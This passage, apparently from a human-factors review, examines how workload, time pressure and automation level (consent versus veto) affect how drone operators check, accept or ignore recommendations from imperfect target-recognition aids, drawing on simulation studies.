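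The score at which the aid should mark an object also depends on where the drone is, because the rule sets a minimum chance that the object is a target, and the score needed to reach that chance changes with the base rate. Over a vehicle park where half of the objects are targets, the aid should mark an object on evidence 49 times weaker than over ground where 2% are targets, so a fixed score threshold will be wrong in at least one of these places.

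The harm done by taking time for an inspection also depends on the operator's workload. Spending ten seconds on a false mark matters little when one drone is crossing empty ground, but a lot when four drones are sending images and some will expire unopened. This favours a higher threshold when the operator is busy. But a busy operator also finds fewer unmarked targets, which makes the aid's marks more valuable and favours a lower threshold. With the illustrative figures for reconnaissance, if the harm per inspection became five times as great and the share of unmarked targets found fell from 30% to 10%, the lowest probability of a target that would justify a mark would rise from 1.7% to about 6%.

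## How task load and the number of vehicles change dependence on the aid

Suppose that each drone sends two alerts a minute and that the operator needs eight seconds to check one. Checking every alert takes 32 seconds a minute with two drones and 64 seconds with four, so with four drones some alerts must go unchecked even if the operator has nothing else to do. The operator usually also has to answer messages, watch gauges and approve routes. If that work takes 20 seconds a minute, the operator has time to check only five of the eight alerts that four drones send.

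Alerts don't arrive at even intervals either. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait before a check begins is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho\, t}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where *t* is the time one check takes and ρ is the share of the operator's time that checking fills. For an operator with no other work, this gives:

| Drones | Alerts a minute | Checking time a minute | Average wait |
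|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 | 4 | 32 s | 4.6 s |
| 3 | 6 | 48 s | 16 s |
| 4 | 8 | 64 s | keeps growing |

With three drones, the operator is free for 12 seconds of every minute, yet an alert waits 16 seconds on average. Weapon-release images in the ALOA simulation expire after 20 seconds, so with waits this long, many would expire before the operator finished with them.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can control has to include the time drones spend waiting for the operator's attention. Including it lowered their estimates by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators failing to notice that a vehicle needed them, and some came from queues. *Provocation* (2007), a short essay, questions whether to look for an ideal number of drones per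 operator at all. It warns that pressure to assign more drones to each operator will lead to overload and confused responses.

An operator without time to check an alert can still accept it, reject it or let it expire, and the best choice depends on the aid. If 80% of the aid's recommendations are right, accepting them unchecked is wrong one time in five. In the earlier example with rare targets, where 27% of alerts were right, it would be wrong nearly three times in four.

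### Less monitoring when other tasks compete

The usual theory is that people monitor an aid less when other tasks compete for their attention. It rests largely on *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who had 24 volunteers do three jobs at once in a simplified flight simulation. The volunteers tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while software monitored the engine gauges and handled malfunctions. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, and the volunteers had to spot it themselves.

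For some volunteers, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels. Volunteers with constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions that the software missed, compared with 82% for those with alternating reliability. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to monitor the engine, and they detected nearly all the malfunctions that the software missed.

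In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain the effect more generally as people shifting their limited attention from the automated task to the ones they have to do by hand. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Load alone isn't enough to produce the effect, however, because the volunteers whose automation alternated in reliability had the same three tasks and still caught most of the misses.

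The 1993 experiment tested reliance in the sense used here, because the volunteers had to notice failures that the software didn't report. It didn't test whether busy people accept false alarms. Moray and Inagaki later objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, so even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures.

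The earlier rule, that a look is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the harm from neglecting other work, makes this objection more precise. Suppose that overlooking a target is 1,000 times as bad as neglecting other work during one look. In the example with 20 targets in 1,000 objects, 0.21% of unmarked objects are targets, so the expected benefit of looking at one is 2.1 times the harm. If the operator becomes busier and that harm triples, looking at unmarked objects is no longer worthwhile. Even then, the expected benefit of checking an alert is 90 times the harm.

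A sensible operator under growing load would therefore stop searching unmarked images long before they stopped checking alerts. To an observer, this would look exactly like complacency. The operator has to choose among accepting, rejecting and ignoring alerts only when there is too little time to check even those.

### Overload in the ALOA simulation

In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) had 101 students supervise four drones for an hour in the ALOA simulation. They did the same two image tasks as in the low-demand study described earlier, counting diamonds and approving weapon releases. The aid was right 80% of the time on both tasks. About half of the students worked under management by consent and the others under management by exception. They had 20 or 30 seconds to deal with each image.

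Lin varied the load by changing the frequency of the less important tasks, such as answering radio calls, clicking on warning lights and comparing pairs of digits, while keeping the number of drones and images the same. The thesis gives the rates as 6 and 14 tasks a minute, but its list of the tasks that changed adds up to 102 an hour at low load and 820 at high load, or about 2 and 14 a minute. It is therefore unclear whether the high-load group had about two or eight times as much to do.

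| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Accuracy, both image tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Weapon-release images never opened | about 6 | 12 |
| Counting images never opened | about 2 | about 5 |
| Agreement with the aid, weapon release | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Agreement with the aid, counting | about 76% | about 76% |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages that Lin reports.)

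High load made the students less accurate and roughly doubled the number of images they never opened. It did not make them accept more of the aid's recommendations. Agreement with the aid barely changed on the counting task and fell by about five percentage points on weapon release, the harder task.

*Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) presents the fall in agreement as a surprise. The researchers had expected busy students to save effort by following an aid that was right 80% of the time. But Lin's thesis, which analyses the same data, gives the opposite hypothesis, that students would follow the aid more when load was low. The result still stands, but it can't count as evidence against a firm prediction.

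The students were right on 75.7% of weapon-release images on average, so they would have done better by accepting all of the aid's recommendations. Under management by exception, they could have reached 80% without opening any images.

Lin's measure of agreement is a bigger problem. Under management by consent, Lin counted an image that timed out as one where the student had not followed the aid. A student who opened fewer images would therefore seem to depend on the aid less, even if they treated its recommendations the same way. Under management by exception, the system carried out the recommendation when time ran out, so an unopened image would presumably count as agreement.

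Made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 60 weapon-release images, and students neglect 6 at low load and 12 at high load. At both loads, they agree with the aid on 80% of the images they answer.

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Measured agreement, by consent | 72% | 64% |
| Measured agreement, by exception | 82% | 84% |
| Average | 77% | 74% |

The average falls by three percentage points although nobody has changed how they use the aid. The actual fall was about five points, so neglect could plausibly explain more than half of it. Hurried guessing could explain some of the rest. If students guessed at random on a tenth of the images they answered, their agreement on those they answered would fall from 80% to 77%.

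There is some evidence that students also overrode the aid deliberately. Lin and colleagues found that highly conscientious students were especially likely to override it under high load, and suggest that these students were taking charge personally. According to the thesis, conscientious students also performed better when the load was high. Images that timed out under consent counted as errors, so these students probably did not agree less just because they let more images expire.

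The study is therefore good evidence that overload leads to neglect, but weaker evidence that it leads to disuse. The system's default also seems to matter. Students under management by exception left more images unopened than those under management by consent (an average of 7.1 against 5.1) and agreed with the aid slightly more often, but they did not rate their workload lower.

### When load leads to acceptance, neglect or rejection

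Task load increased dependence on the aid in the 1993 experiment but, if anything, reduced it in Lin's. This apparent conflict may arise because the easiest response differed between the two tasks. In the engine task, a busy person could follow the software by doing nothing. In the weapon-release task under consent, following the aid meant noticing a new row in the queue, opening the image and clicking. Overriding the aid took about the same effort, so the quickest way to save time was to ignore the image completely.

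If overload mainly makes operators do less, then what the system does when the operator does nothing will determine how overload affects dependence. This explanation fits the two experiments, but neither was designed to test it, and Lin found no clear sign that load affected dependence differently under management by consent than under management by exception.

It also doesn't explain why someone who has already opened an image would reject good advice. With the tanks visible on the screen, comparing barrels may feel more natural than working out how far to trust a recommendation. A student who is short of time might judge the tanks quickly and not work out whether to trust the aid. The counting task had eight possible answers, and the aid highlighted one, so a rough count could confirm the aid's number but would rarely give the student enough confidence to choose another. That would explain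 why load reduced agreement on one task and not the other, though nobody has tested it.

### One drone against two

In the 2003 experiment described earlier, the Illinois group had every pilot fly one mission with one drone and one with two. The second drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The paper's abstract mentions 24 pilots, but its method section and statistics describe 36, with 12 in each of three groups. One group steered by hand. Another also steered by hand but heard its instructions and an alarm for system failures instead of having to read them. The third had an autopilot.

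All three groups searched for the bunkers without a recognition aid.

| | One drone | Two drones |
|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found, steering by hand | 57% | 40% |
| Bunkers found, spoken information and alarm | 45% | 28% |
| Bunkers found, autopilot | 92% | 79% |
| Failures detected, steering by hand | 85% | 73% |
| Failures detected, spoken information and alarm | 92% | 98% |
| Failures detected, autopilot | 93% | 83% |

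Adding a second drone reduced the share of bunkers found by 13 to 17 percentage points in every group. Pilots who steered by hand found fewer mainly because they missed more of the bunkers that came into view. They found 76% of those with one drone and 52% with two. They also sometimes flew off course and never had the bunker on the screen, but this was a smaller part of the drop.

The second drone helped pilots find more targets in total, even though their detection rate fell. Each mission had ten legs, with one bunker on each. If each drone in a pair flew a full set of ten legs, pilots with the autopilot found about 9 of 10 bunkers with one drone and 16 of 20 with two, so they also overlooked more with two. A commander who wants as many sightings as possible would choose two drones, while one who needs to be sure that a particular road is clear would choose one.

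The failure alarm was still useful when pilots had two drones. Pilots with the alarm detected failures in 3.6 seconds on average with one drone and 3.9 seconds with two, while pilots who steered by hand without it slowed from 7.2 to 10.9 seconds. A good recognition aid might similarly keep a second drone from disrupting the target search. But this alarm never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show how a second drone changes dependence on an imperfect aid.

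Wickens and colleagues also studied how pilots handled overlapping tasks on the two monitors, such as a bunker on one and a system failure on the other. Pilots who steered by hand took longer to complete both tasks than they would have taken doing one after the other, apparently because they kept switching between them. This delay was much smaller for pilots with spoken information or the autopilot.

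In the group's 2002 experiment, pilots who were busy inspecting a target were often slow to respond to the failure alarm. The pilots in the 2003 experiment responded almost every time, even during inspections. The main difference was that they could win $10 or $5 for being first or second in a group of six. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the earlier pilots had chosen to finish one job before turning to the next and could have done otherwise. The two experiments used different pilots, and there were too few failures of each type for a statistical test. Still, the comparison suggests that neglect under load depends partly on what operators think matters and should not be treated as a fixed limit.

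### More vehicles or more events

Each drone in the 2003 experiment had its own bunkers, failures and messages, so doubling the number of vehicles also doubled the number of events. Lin added events but kept the number of vehicles at four. Neither experiment tested what happens when the number of vehicles rises but the number of events stays the same.

In principle, another vehicle adds work of its own, because the operator has to remember where it is and what it is doing, and needs a moment to get their bearings when turning to its images. Suppose each switch between drones takes three seconds, each alert takes eight seconds to check, and four alerts arrive every minute in random order. With two drones, half of the alerts require a switch, so the operator spends 32 seconds a minute checking and 6 switching. With four drones, three quarters require a switch, which raises switching time to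 9 seconds. Doubling the drones without changing the alert rate therefore adds 3 seconds of work a minute, while doubling the alerts from the same two drones adds 38.

On these assumptions, most of the load from extra drones comes from the alerts they send. That share would change if drones needed a lot of attention between alerts, or if operators took 15 seconds instead of three to get their bearings. An experimenter could measure the share by comparing two drones that each send four alerts a minute with four drones that each send two.

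Cummings, Clare and Hart, in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), kept the fleet the same but varied how often the software prompted the operator to consider a new schedule. The study therefore concerned planning advice, not target recognition. Operators who generally replanned when prompted tended to do better than those who replanned at times they chose. That doesn't prove that following the prompts helped, because operators decided how often to follow them, and those who usually did may have been more capable to begin with.

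In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) varied both the number of drones and the accuracy of the aid. Operators in a simulated target-acquisition task supervised one, two or four drones, with an aid whose recommendations were right 100% or 95% of the time. They worked manually, by consent or by exception, and did best by consent.

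The two aids were very similar, and both were far better than current detectors on unfamiliar terrain. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes an average of one mistake in 20 recommendations. If each drone produces two recommendations a minute, an operator with one drone sees a mistake about every ten minutes, while an operator with four sees one about every two and a half minutes. The operator with four drones has less time to check each recommendation, which should increase dependence, but learns much sooner that the aid can be wrong, which should reduce it. A comparison between one and four drones can therefore show little change even if both effects are strong. Levinthal and Wickens's comparison of two and four drones could have the same problem.

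A simple remedy would be to show every operator the same number of correct and incorrect recommendations during training, before changing the number of drones.

### Time pressure

An operator with no other tasks can still have too little time to examine an image, because the drone may pass a vehicle within a few seconds. In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice and Keller found that people doing a target-detection task followed an aid more when they had less time.

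Depending more on the aid can be right when operators have less time to look, because they collect less evidence themselves. In the earlier calculation, the best possible operator weighted each judge's evidence in proportion to that judge's sensitivity. For a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0, the person's own impression should get 43% of the weight. If a shorter look halves the person's d′, that share falls to 27%. An operator who kept treating the aid as before would then give it too little weight.

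A rise in agreement with the aid under time pressure could be misuse or good judgement. To tell which, an experimenter has to measure how well the same people do without the aid in the same short time. It also helps to count separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. People who accept more of both are simply following the aid more, while those who accept more correct advice but no more incorrect advice are still using what they can see.

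Time pressure on a whole mission can have less consistent effects. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had one person manage four highly automated drones that had to strike a list of targets within set times. The software advised on the schedule but did not mark targets. Operators who received explicit recommendations and could ask for more time became preoccupied with perfecting the schedule. Those who became overloaded coped in two quite different ways, one more successful than the other. Operators whose system acted unless they objected showed signs of accepting its actions uncritically, which fits the idea that busy people tend to follow the default.

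### Aids that switch on when load rises

If an aid helps most when the operator is busy, the system could switch it on only then. De Visser and Parasuraman tested this in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (2011). Unlike most of the studies above, theirs used a target recognition aid. Participants ran simulated reconnaissance missions with several air and ground vehicles.

In De Visser and Parasuraman's first experiment, the recognition aid had low, medium or high reliability, and the person and aid together did better than either alone. In the second, participants had no aid, an aid that was always on, or an adaptive aid that switched on when task load was high. Those with the adaptive aid reported a lower workload than the other two groups, and more trust and self-confidence. The researchers conclude that an imperfect aid can help even under high load. They claim that switching it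 on and off has extra benefits for trust and workload, but not that it helps people find more targets.

Higher trust helps only if the aid is accurate enough to justify it. An adaptive aid also turns on when the operator has the least time to check it, so the operator may learn little about its mistakes. When the aid can be off, an unmarked image can mean either that the software found nothing or that it wasn't running. An operator who confuses the two could skip unexamined images, so the display needs to show clearly whether the aid was on when the drone took each image.

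The system also needs a way to detect when the operator is overloaded. De Visser and Parasuraman used the task load itself, which is easy to measure but doesn't account for differences between people. In an earlier experiment, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) switched the aid on when a participant began to overlook changes on a map. This method responds to the individual, but only after performance has begun to suffer.

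In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) want to measure workload directly. They distinguish task load, the amount of work to be done, from mental workload, which also depends on the person's experience, effort, stress and fatigue. The researchers recorded the brain activity and eye movements of five aerospace students as they supervised several drones in a simulated search for wildfires. The two recordings combined had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of how much each student was doing.

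The correlation with task load is promising, but the 30-minute mission became steadily harder, so other things that changed over that time, such as tiredness or familiarity with the display, could have produced some of it. A mission that alternated busy and quiet periods would be a better test. Planke and colleagues measured workload but did not use it to control an aid, so the risk of switching one on at the wrong moment is still unknown.

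## When and how operators check a recommendation

An operator who makes time to check a recommendation can still end up accepting a wrong one. A check takes several steps, and a failure at any step is enough to let the error through. In the ALOA weapon-release task, the steps look like this:

| Step | What the operator does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees a new row in the queue | The operator is busy with another window until the row expires |
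| Open | Clicks on the row to open the photograph | The operator leaves the photograph closed |
| Look | Examines the tanks' gun barrels | The operator sees the red boxes but skips some barrels |
| Compare | Judges whether the barrels fit the boxes | The operator looks at a barrel without taking in its length |
| Respond | Clicks on the answer that the aid didn't recommend | Time runs out, or the operator sees the mismatch and trusts the aid anyway |

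If an operator completes each step 95% of the time, and failures at different steps are unrelated, they catch only about 77% of the aid's wrong recommendations.

Operators may miss a recommendation entirely when several drones are sending alerts. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built a search-and-rescue simulation with six drones and a software adviser. In a preliminary test, the drones' alerts appeared in one tab and the adviser's messages in another. Operators felt pressed to deal with the alerts and often missed the adviser's important messages. The researchers then put the alerts and messages in one list, with a different colour for each source.

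### When a check is worth the time

The earlier rule for looking at raw data assumed that a look always settles the matter. Often it doesn't, so the rule needs another term. For an operator who would otherwise accept the recommendation, a check is worthwhile if

$$p \times r \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *r* is the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the time in neglected work.

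Suppose the advice is wrong one time in ten, a check reveals 80% of errors, an uncorrected error means a loss of 100, and the time spent checking means a loss of 5. Checking then prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, which is more than 5, so it is worthwhile. If a check reveals only 40% of errors, it prevents an average loss of only 4, and the operator should skip it. A sharper image can therefore make checking worthwhile without any change in the aid. Blur has a less predictable effect on the value of checking, because it makes the aid more likely to be wrong but the operator less likely to see the error.

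A check can also do harm, because the operator may reject correct advice. If *q* is the chance that a check leads to this mistake and *K* is the resulting loss, the condition becomes

$$p\,r\,L > c + (1-p)\,q\,K$$

With the first set of numbers and *K* also at 100, wrongly rejecting 3% of correct recommendations raises the cost from 5 to 7.7, so checking is still slightly better than not checking. At 5%, the cost is 9.5 and checking is worse. Such a small percentage matters because nine in ten recommendations are correct, so the operator has nine chances to reject a correct one for every chance to catch a wrong one.

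In two experiments reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people using a decision aid mostly did worse than the aid would have alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person had made their own assessment.

The rule also applies to an operator who would otherwise reject an alert because most alerts are wrong. Here, *p* is the chance the alert is right, and *L* is the loss from a missed target.

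Nobody expects operators to do these calculations, but the rule predicts that they will check more after seeing the aid make mistakes, and less when they are busy or when checking is laborious.

### Counting the evidence people open

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested these predictions with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The aid diagnosed system faults rather than recognizing targets, but the researchers could record exactly which evidence a participant opened before accepting a diagnosis.

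When a fault occurs in the simulation, an alarm lights up and the aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The software hides the relevant readings until the participant clicks on them, then shows each one for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which checks were needed to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, others require three or four, and the hardest require two readings and two test adjustments to the system. Participants also have to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

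Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave this task to 24 people and found that many did not check all the evidence. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, and most of them had skipped some of the evidence. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more thoroughly, but still not completely.

Later experiments with the same simulation showed that operators can make the error even after a complete check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The other three received identical diagnoses, but one of them also got a list of recommended actions, and another had an aid that carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and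 that they should check every diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

When the diagnosis was correct, students completed 93.5% of the steps needed for a full check. The share fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest, as the rule predicts for laborious checks. Most of the shortfall on the hardest faults came from students whose aid carried out the repair itself. They tended to open the readings but skip the test adjustments. Over time, all three groups also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making the check less conclusive.

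Despite this fairly thorough checking, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. The readings were clear enough, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. Even if all 24 students who caught the error had checked completely, 11 of the 35 complete checks would have failed, so *r* in the checking rule was at most 69%. The readings in this simulation also contradict a wrong diagnosis far more plainly than a few pixels in a drone image would.

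Students with an aid still did better, getting about 18.6 of the 19 faults in those three blocks right on average, compared with about 17.3 for students without one.

### Looking without taking in

Manzey and colleagues think most of the 11 students looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. Their evidence is that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual.

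The timing alone doesn't show what students noticed. Some may have spent longer because they had already noticed a contradiction, and a student who noticed one but quickly dismissed it would leave the same short record as one who noticed nothing. A second experiment, with 88 students, therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen.

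Eleven students had accepted the aid's diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, and that student could not clearly explain why.

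Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. Accepting the diagnosis may still have changed what some students remembered, and the finding depends on four people. But if the finding is right, requiring operators to open every image before approving a recommendation would prevent only some of their errors.

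### Seeing the aid fail

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. With so few errors, the difference is only just significant (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.05), but it is consistent with the records of checking. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary evidence, compared with 92.0% for the others. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference.

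The early failure also lowered the students' trust. Their ratings recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything throughout. A questionnaire alone, given late in the session, would have suggested that the effect of the failure was wearing off. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn about such gaps in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, because trust can't be observed directly and ratings, behaviour and bodily signals each reflect a different part of it.

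Practice with failures seems to help mainly with the kind of failure that people have practised. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed some of their 24 participants to faults that the aid missed completely. These participants became better at watching for faults while the alarm was silent, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully or follow fewer wrong ones. Here, 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, against 21% in the other 2008 study. The results of these similar experiments differ too much for any single percentage to be a good estimate of how often operators would accept a wrong mark.

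The result fits the distinction between compliance and reliance. It suggests that training with a recognition aid should include both false marks and unmarked targets, because experience with one may not prepare trainees for the other.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from accepting wrong advice. The 2012 results are consistent with their conclusion about instructions, since an explicit warning did not prevent the students from accepting wrong advice. But the results also suggest that experiencing a failure directly can reduce the problem considerably without eliminating it.

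However, the students learned of their mistakes quickly, because after a wrong repair order the warning light stayed red and they had to control the system by hand. A drone operator who accepts a false mark may not find out for hours, if ever. To have a similar effect, training would probably have to show operators the correct answer soon after each decision.

### Access to the raw data

People can check an alert only if the system lets them see the evidence. In the first of their four 2014 alarm experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave participants no way to check. When half or fewer of the alarms were right, most participants adopted one of two strategies that both involved ignoring many alarms. In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data, and they ignored far fewer alarms.

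Access helped regardless of how much effort a check took, but its effect depended on how much other work people had. Effort and workload should both make checking more burdensome, but a greater burden changes the decision only if it exceeds the benefit of the check. If the benefit is 8, people should check whether the burden is 2 or 4. A demanding second task could raise the burden above 8, because each second spent checking then takes time from something important.

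Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that people who lose trust in an alarm that is often wrong either ignore it, which is unsafe, or check it every time, which slows their other work.

### What click and gaze records can show

The Berlin click records show which readings an operator opened, because each click revealed only one. In most image tasks, one click opens the whole photograph, so the record can't show which tanks the operator examined.

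An eye tracker can provide some of this missing information by distinguishing an operator who never looked at the fifth tank from one who looked at its barrel and misjudged it. The first might benefit from a display that draws attention to unexamined objects, and the second from a better image.

Neither record shows what the operator took in. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode and still got the mode wrong. People can also notice a large or moving object without looking straight at it.

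Recording clicks can also change the behaviour being measured. Checking becomes slow and deliberate when software hides every reading until the operator clicks on it. If all the readings were visible, operators might check more often because a glance is enough, or less thoroughly because nothing prompts them to go through the evidence item by item.

Stopping the task and asking people what they saw comes closest to measuring how they compare the recommendation with the image. It works best once per person, because participants who expect questions may start memorising the screen. A less intrusive method is to compare how long people look at the deciding feature when the aid is right and when it is wrong. If the times are the same, they probably haven't noticed a conflict between the recommendation and the image.

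### Acting unless the operator objects

When an operator supervises several drones, what the system does with unchecked recommendations becomes important. In an MIT experiment with four drones, Cummings and Mitchell compared four levels of automation. At the three lower levels, the operator armed and fired each weapon. At the highest level, the software did both unless the operator vetoed the action, using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that this highest level, called management by exception, performed best on several measures. But it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

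Cummings and Mitchell write that the software fired if the drone was at its assigned target, armed and within the permitted time. It was up to the operator to judge whether the strike was still appropriate. The experiment therefore tested how operators supervised a firing schedule. It did not include management by consent in the strict sense, because at the lower levels of automation operators carried out the actions themselves rather than approving a prepared action.

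Only 12 people took part, probably about three per level of automation, since each person apparently did both sessions at the same level. That is too few to estimate how much more often friendly targets would be destroyed. An increase is plausible, though, because an operator who overlooked a veto box let the weapon fire, whereas overlooking a step at the lower levels lost time on a target.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and an operator leaves 20 of 100 recommendations unchecked. Under consent, the system doesn't act on those 20, so it misses 18 correct strikes. Under exception, it carries out all 20, including two wrong strikes. Exception will score better on almost any measure of targets destroyed on time. But if operators check the same way under both, exception is the better choice only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed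 one.

Whether the aid or the operator carries out the action may also change how carefully people check. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), whose work Manzey and colleagues summarise, used the same life-support simulation with an aid that carried out repairs unless the participant vetoed them. These participants spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses than those who had to carry out the repairs themselves. The aid always waited for a fixed interval, so they saved no time by accepting a diagnosis quickly.

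In the 2012 experiment, by contrast, students could start an automatic repair as soon as they confirmed it. They took 21 seconds, against 28 in the other two aided groups, although some of that difference may be the time the others needed to select a repair from a menu. A fixed waiting period might therefore encourage checking, but only if the operator has nothing more urgent to do while waiting, which is unusual with four drones.

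### Four agents that classify targets

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, studied a task closer to target recognition. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each soldier had to be labelled as friendly, neutral or enemy, and at the end the participant had to choose the route without enemies. In each five-minute mission, the drones failed to photograph two targets. In the conditions where the software suggested or chose labels, it also mislabelled two others.

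All 41 participants in the analysis worked under four conditions. In the manual condition, they chose every label without help. In the advice condition, the software suggested a label, but they still had to select one. In the consent condition, the software selected the label and they confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the software submitted its own labels, which they could review and change.

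| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Wrong route chosen, of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants had significantly better accuracy and lower workload under consent and veto than under the other two conditions, and consent and veto differed little on these measures. But participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected under veto. Average accuracy doesn't show this because it mainly reflects the many labels that the software got right.

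Rebensky and colleagues give the number of targets per mission as both 24 and 26, so a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored about 83% or 85%. The actual average was 88.5%, so participants corrected roughly one of the four errors, net of any they introduced.

It is less clear which condition was best for catching wrong labels. In the results section, the researchers report that corrections became rarer as automation increased, which would favour advice, but in the discussion they favour consent. They report no significance test for the corrections or the routes. They also excluded six people who had extreme trust ratings or took unusually many photographs by hand. These people may have checked much more or much less than average.

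Under advice, participants had to select each label by hand even when the software's suggestion was right. This took time, and a target appeared about every 12 seconds during the five-minute mission. The extra time could explain why overall accuracy was lower under advice than under consent, even if participants corrected more of the wrong labels.

### Sorting alerts into two levels

An operator who can't check everything needs to decide what to check first. For alerts that are already waiting, a reasonable order is by the expected gain per second, or *p* × *r* × *L* divided by the time a check takes. These are made-up examples:

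| Recommendation | Chance it is wrong | Chance a check reveals it | Loss avoided | Time | Gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, clear image | 5% | 90% | 1,000 | 15 s | 3.0 |
| Report, clear image | 10% | 80% | 100 | 5 s | 1.6 |
| Report, blurred image | 30% | 20% | 100 | 10 s | 0.6 |

The recommendation most likely to be wrong comes last in the queue because the operator can do little about it, although sorting only by the software's uncertainty would put it first.

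Barr and colleagues' search system sorts detections more simply, using two confidence thresholds. If a detection exceeds the higher one, the drone stops and waits until the operator has dealt with the alert. If it exceeds only the lower one, the drone scans the area around the object again, while the operator receives a time-limited alert to check if there is time. If the operator ignores this alert, the drone uses the second scan to decide whether to dismiss the detection or, if confidence has risen enough, promote it to a high-confidence alert.

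In the earlier example with 20 targets in 1,000 objects, a strict threshold produced 25 alerts, 15 of them correct. The looser threshold added 42 alerts but only three more targets. If each check takes eight seconds, checking the high-confidence alerts takes about 13 seconds per target found, while checking the added alerts takes 112. It makes sense to let operators choose whether to check the added alerts.

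High-confidence alerts have a different drawback, because a drone stops searching while it waits. If the operator falls behind, several of the six drones could be standing still at once. Operators can prevent this by raising the thresholds, but they rarely did so without prompting. Barr and colleagues re-ran the recorded missions of eight operators in software, using simulated operators who matched their speed and accuracy. For five of the eight, the most targets were found when both thresholds were raised halfway through. For the other three, leaving the thresholds alone was best. Lowering them was never best. This suggests that more alerts would not have helped these operators, although no real person flew the altered missions.

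The experiment with real participants tested the software adviser, which listed up to three suggested next actions, such as opening a particular alert or changing a threshold. Participants found 20% more targets with the adviser than without it (p = 0.04, one-sided test), and their rated workload hardly changed. Both conditions used two levels of alert, so the gain doesn't show whether two levels are better than one. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) discuss two remedies for ignored alarms: graded alarms and access to the raw data. Barr and colleagues' system provides both. A fair test would remove one at a time while keeping the drones, the detector and the number of targets the same.

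## Showing the operator the aid's reasoning

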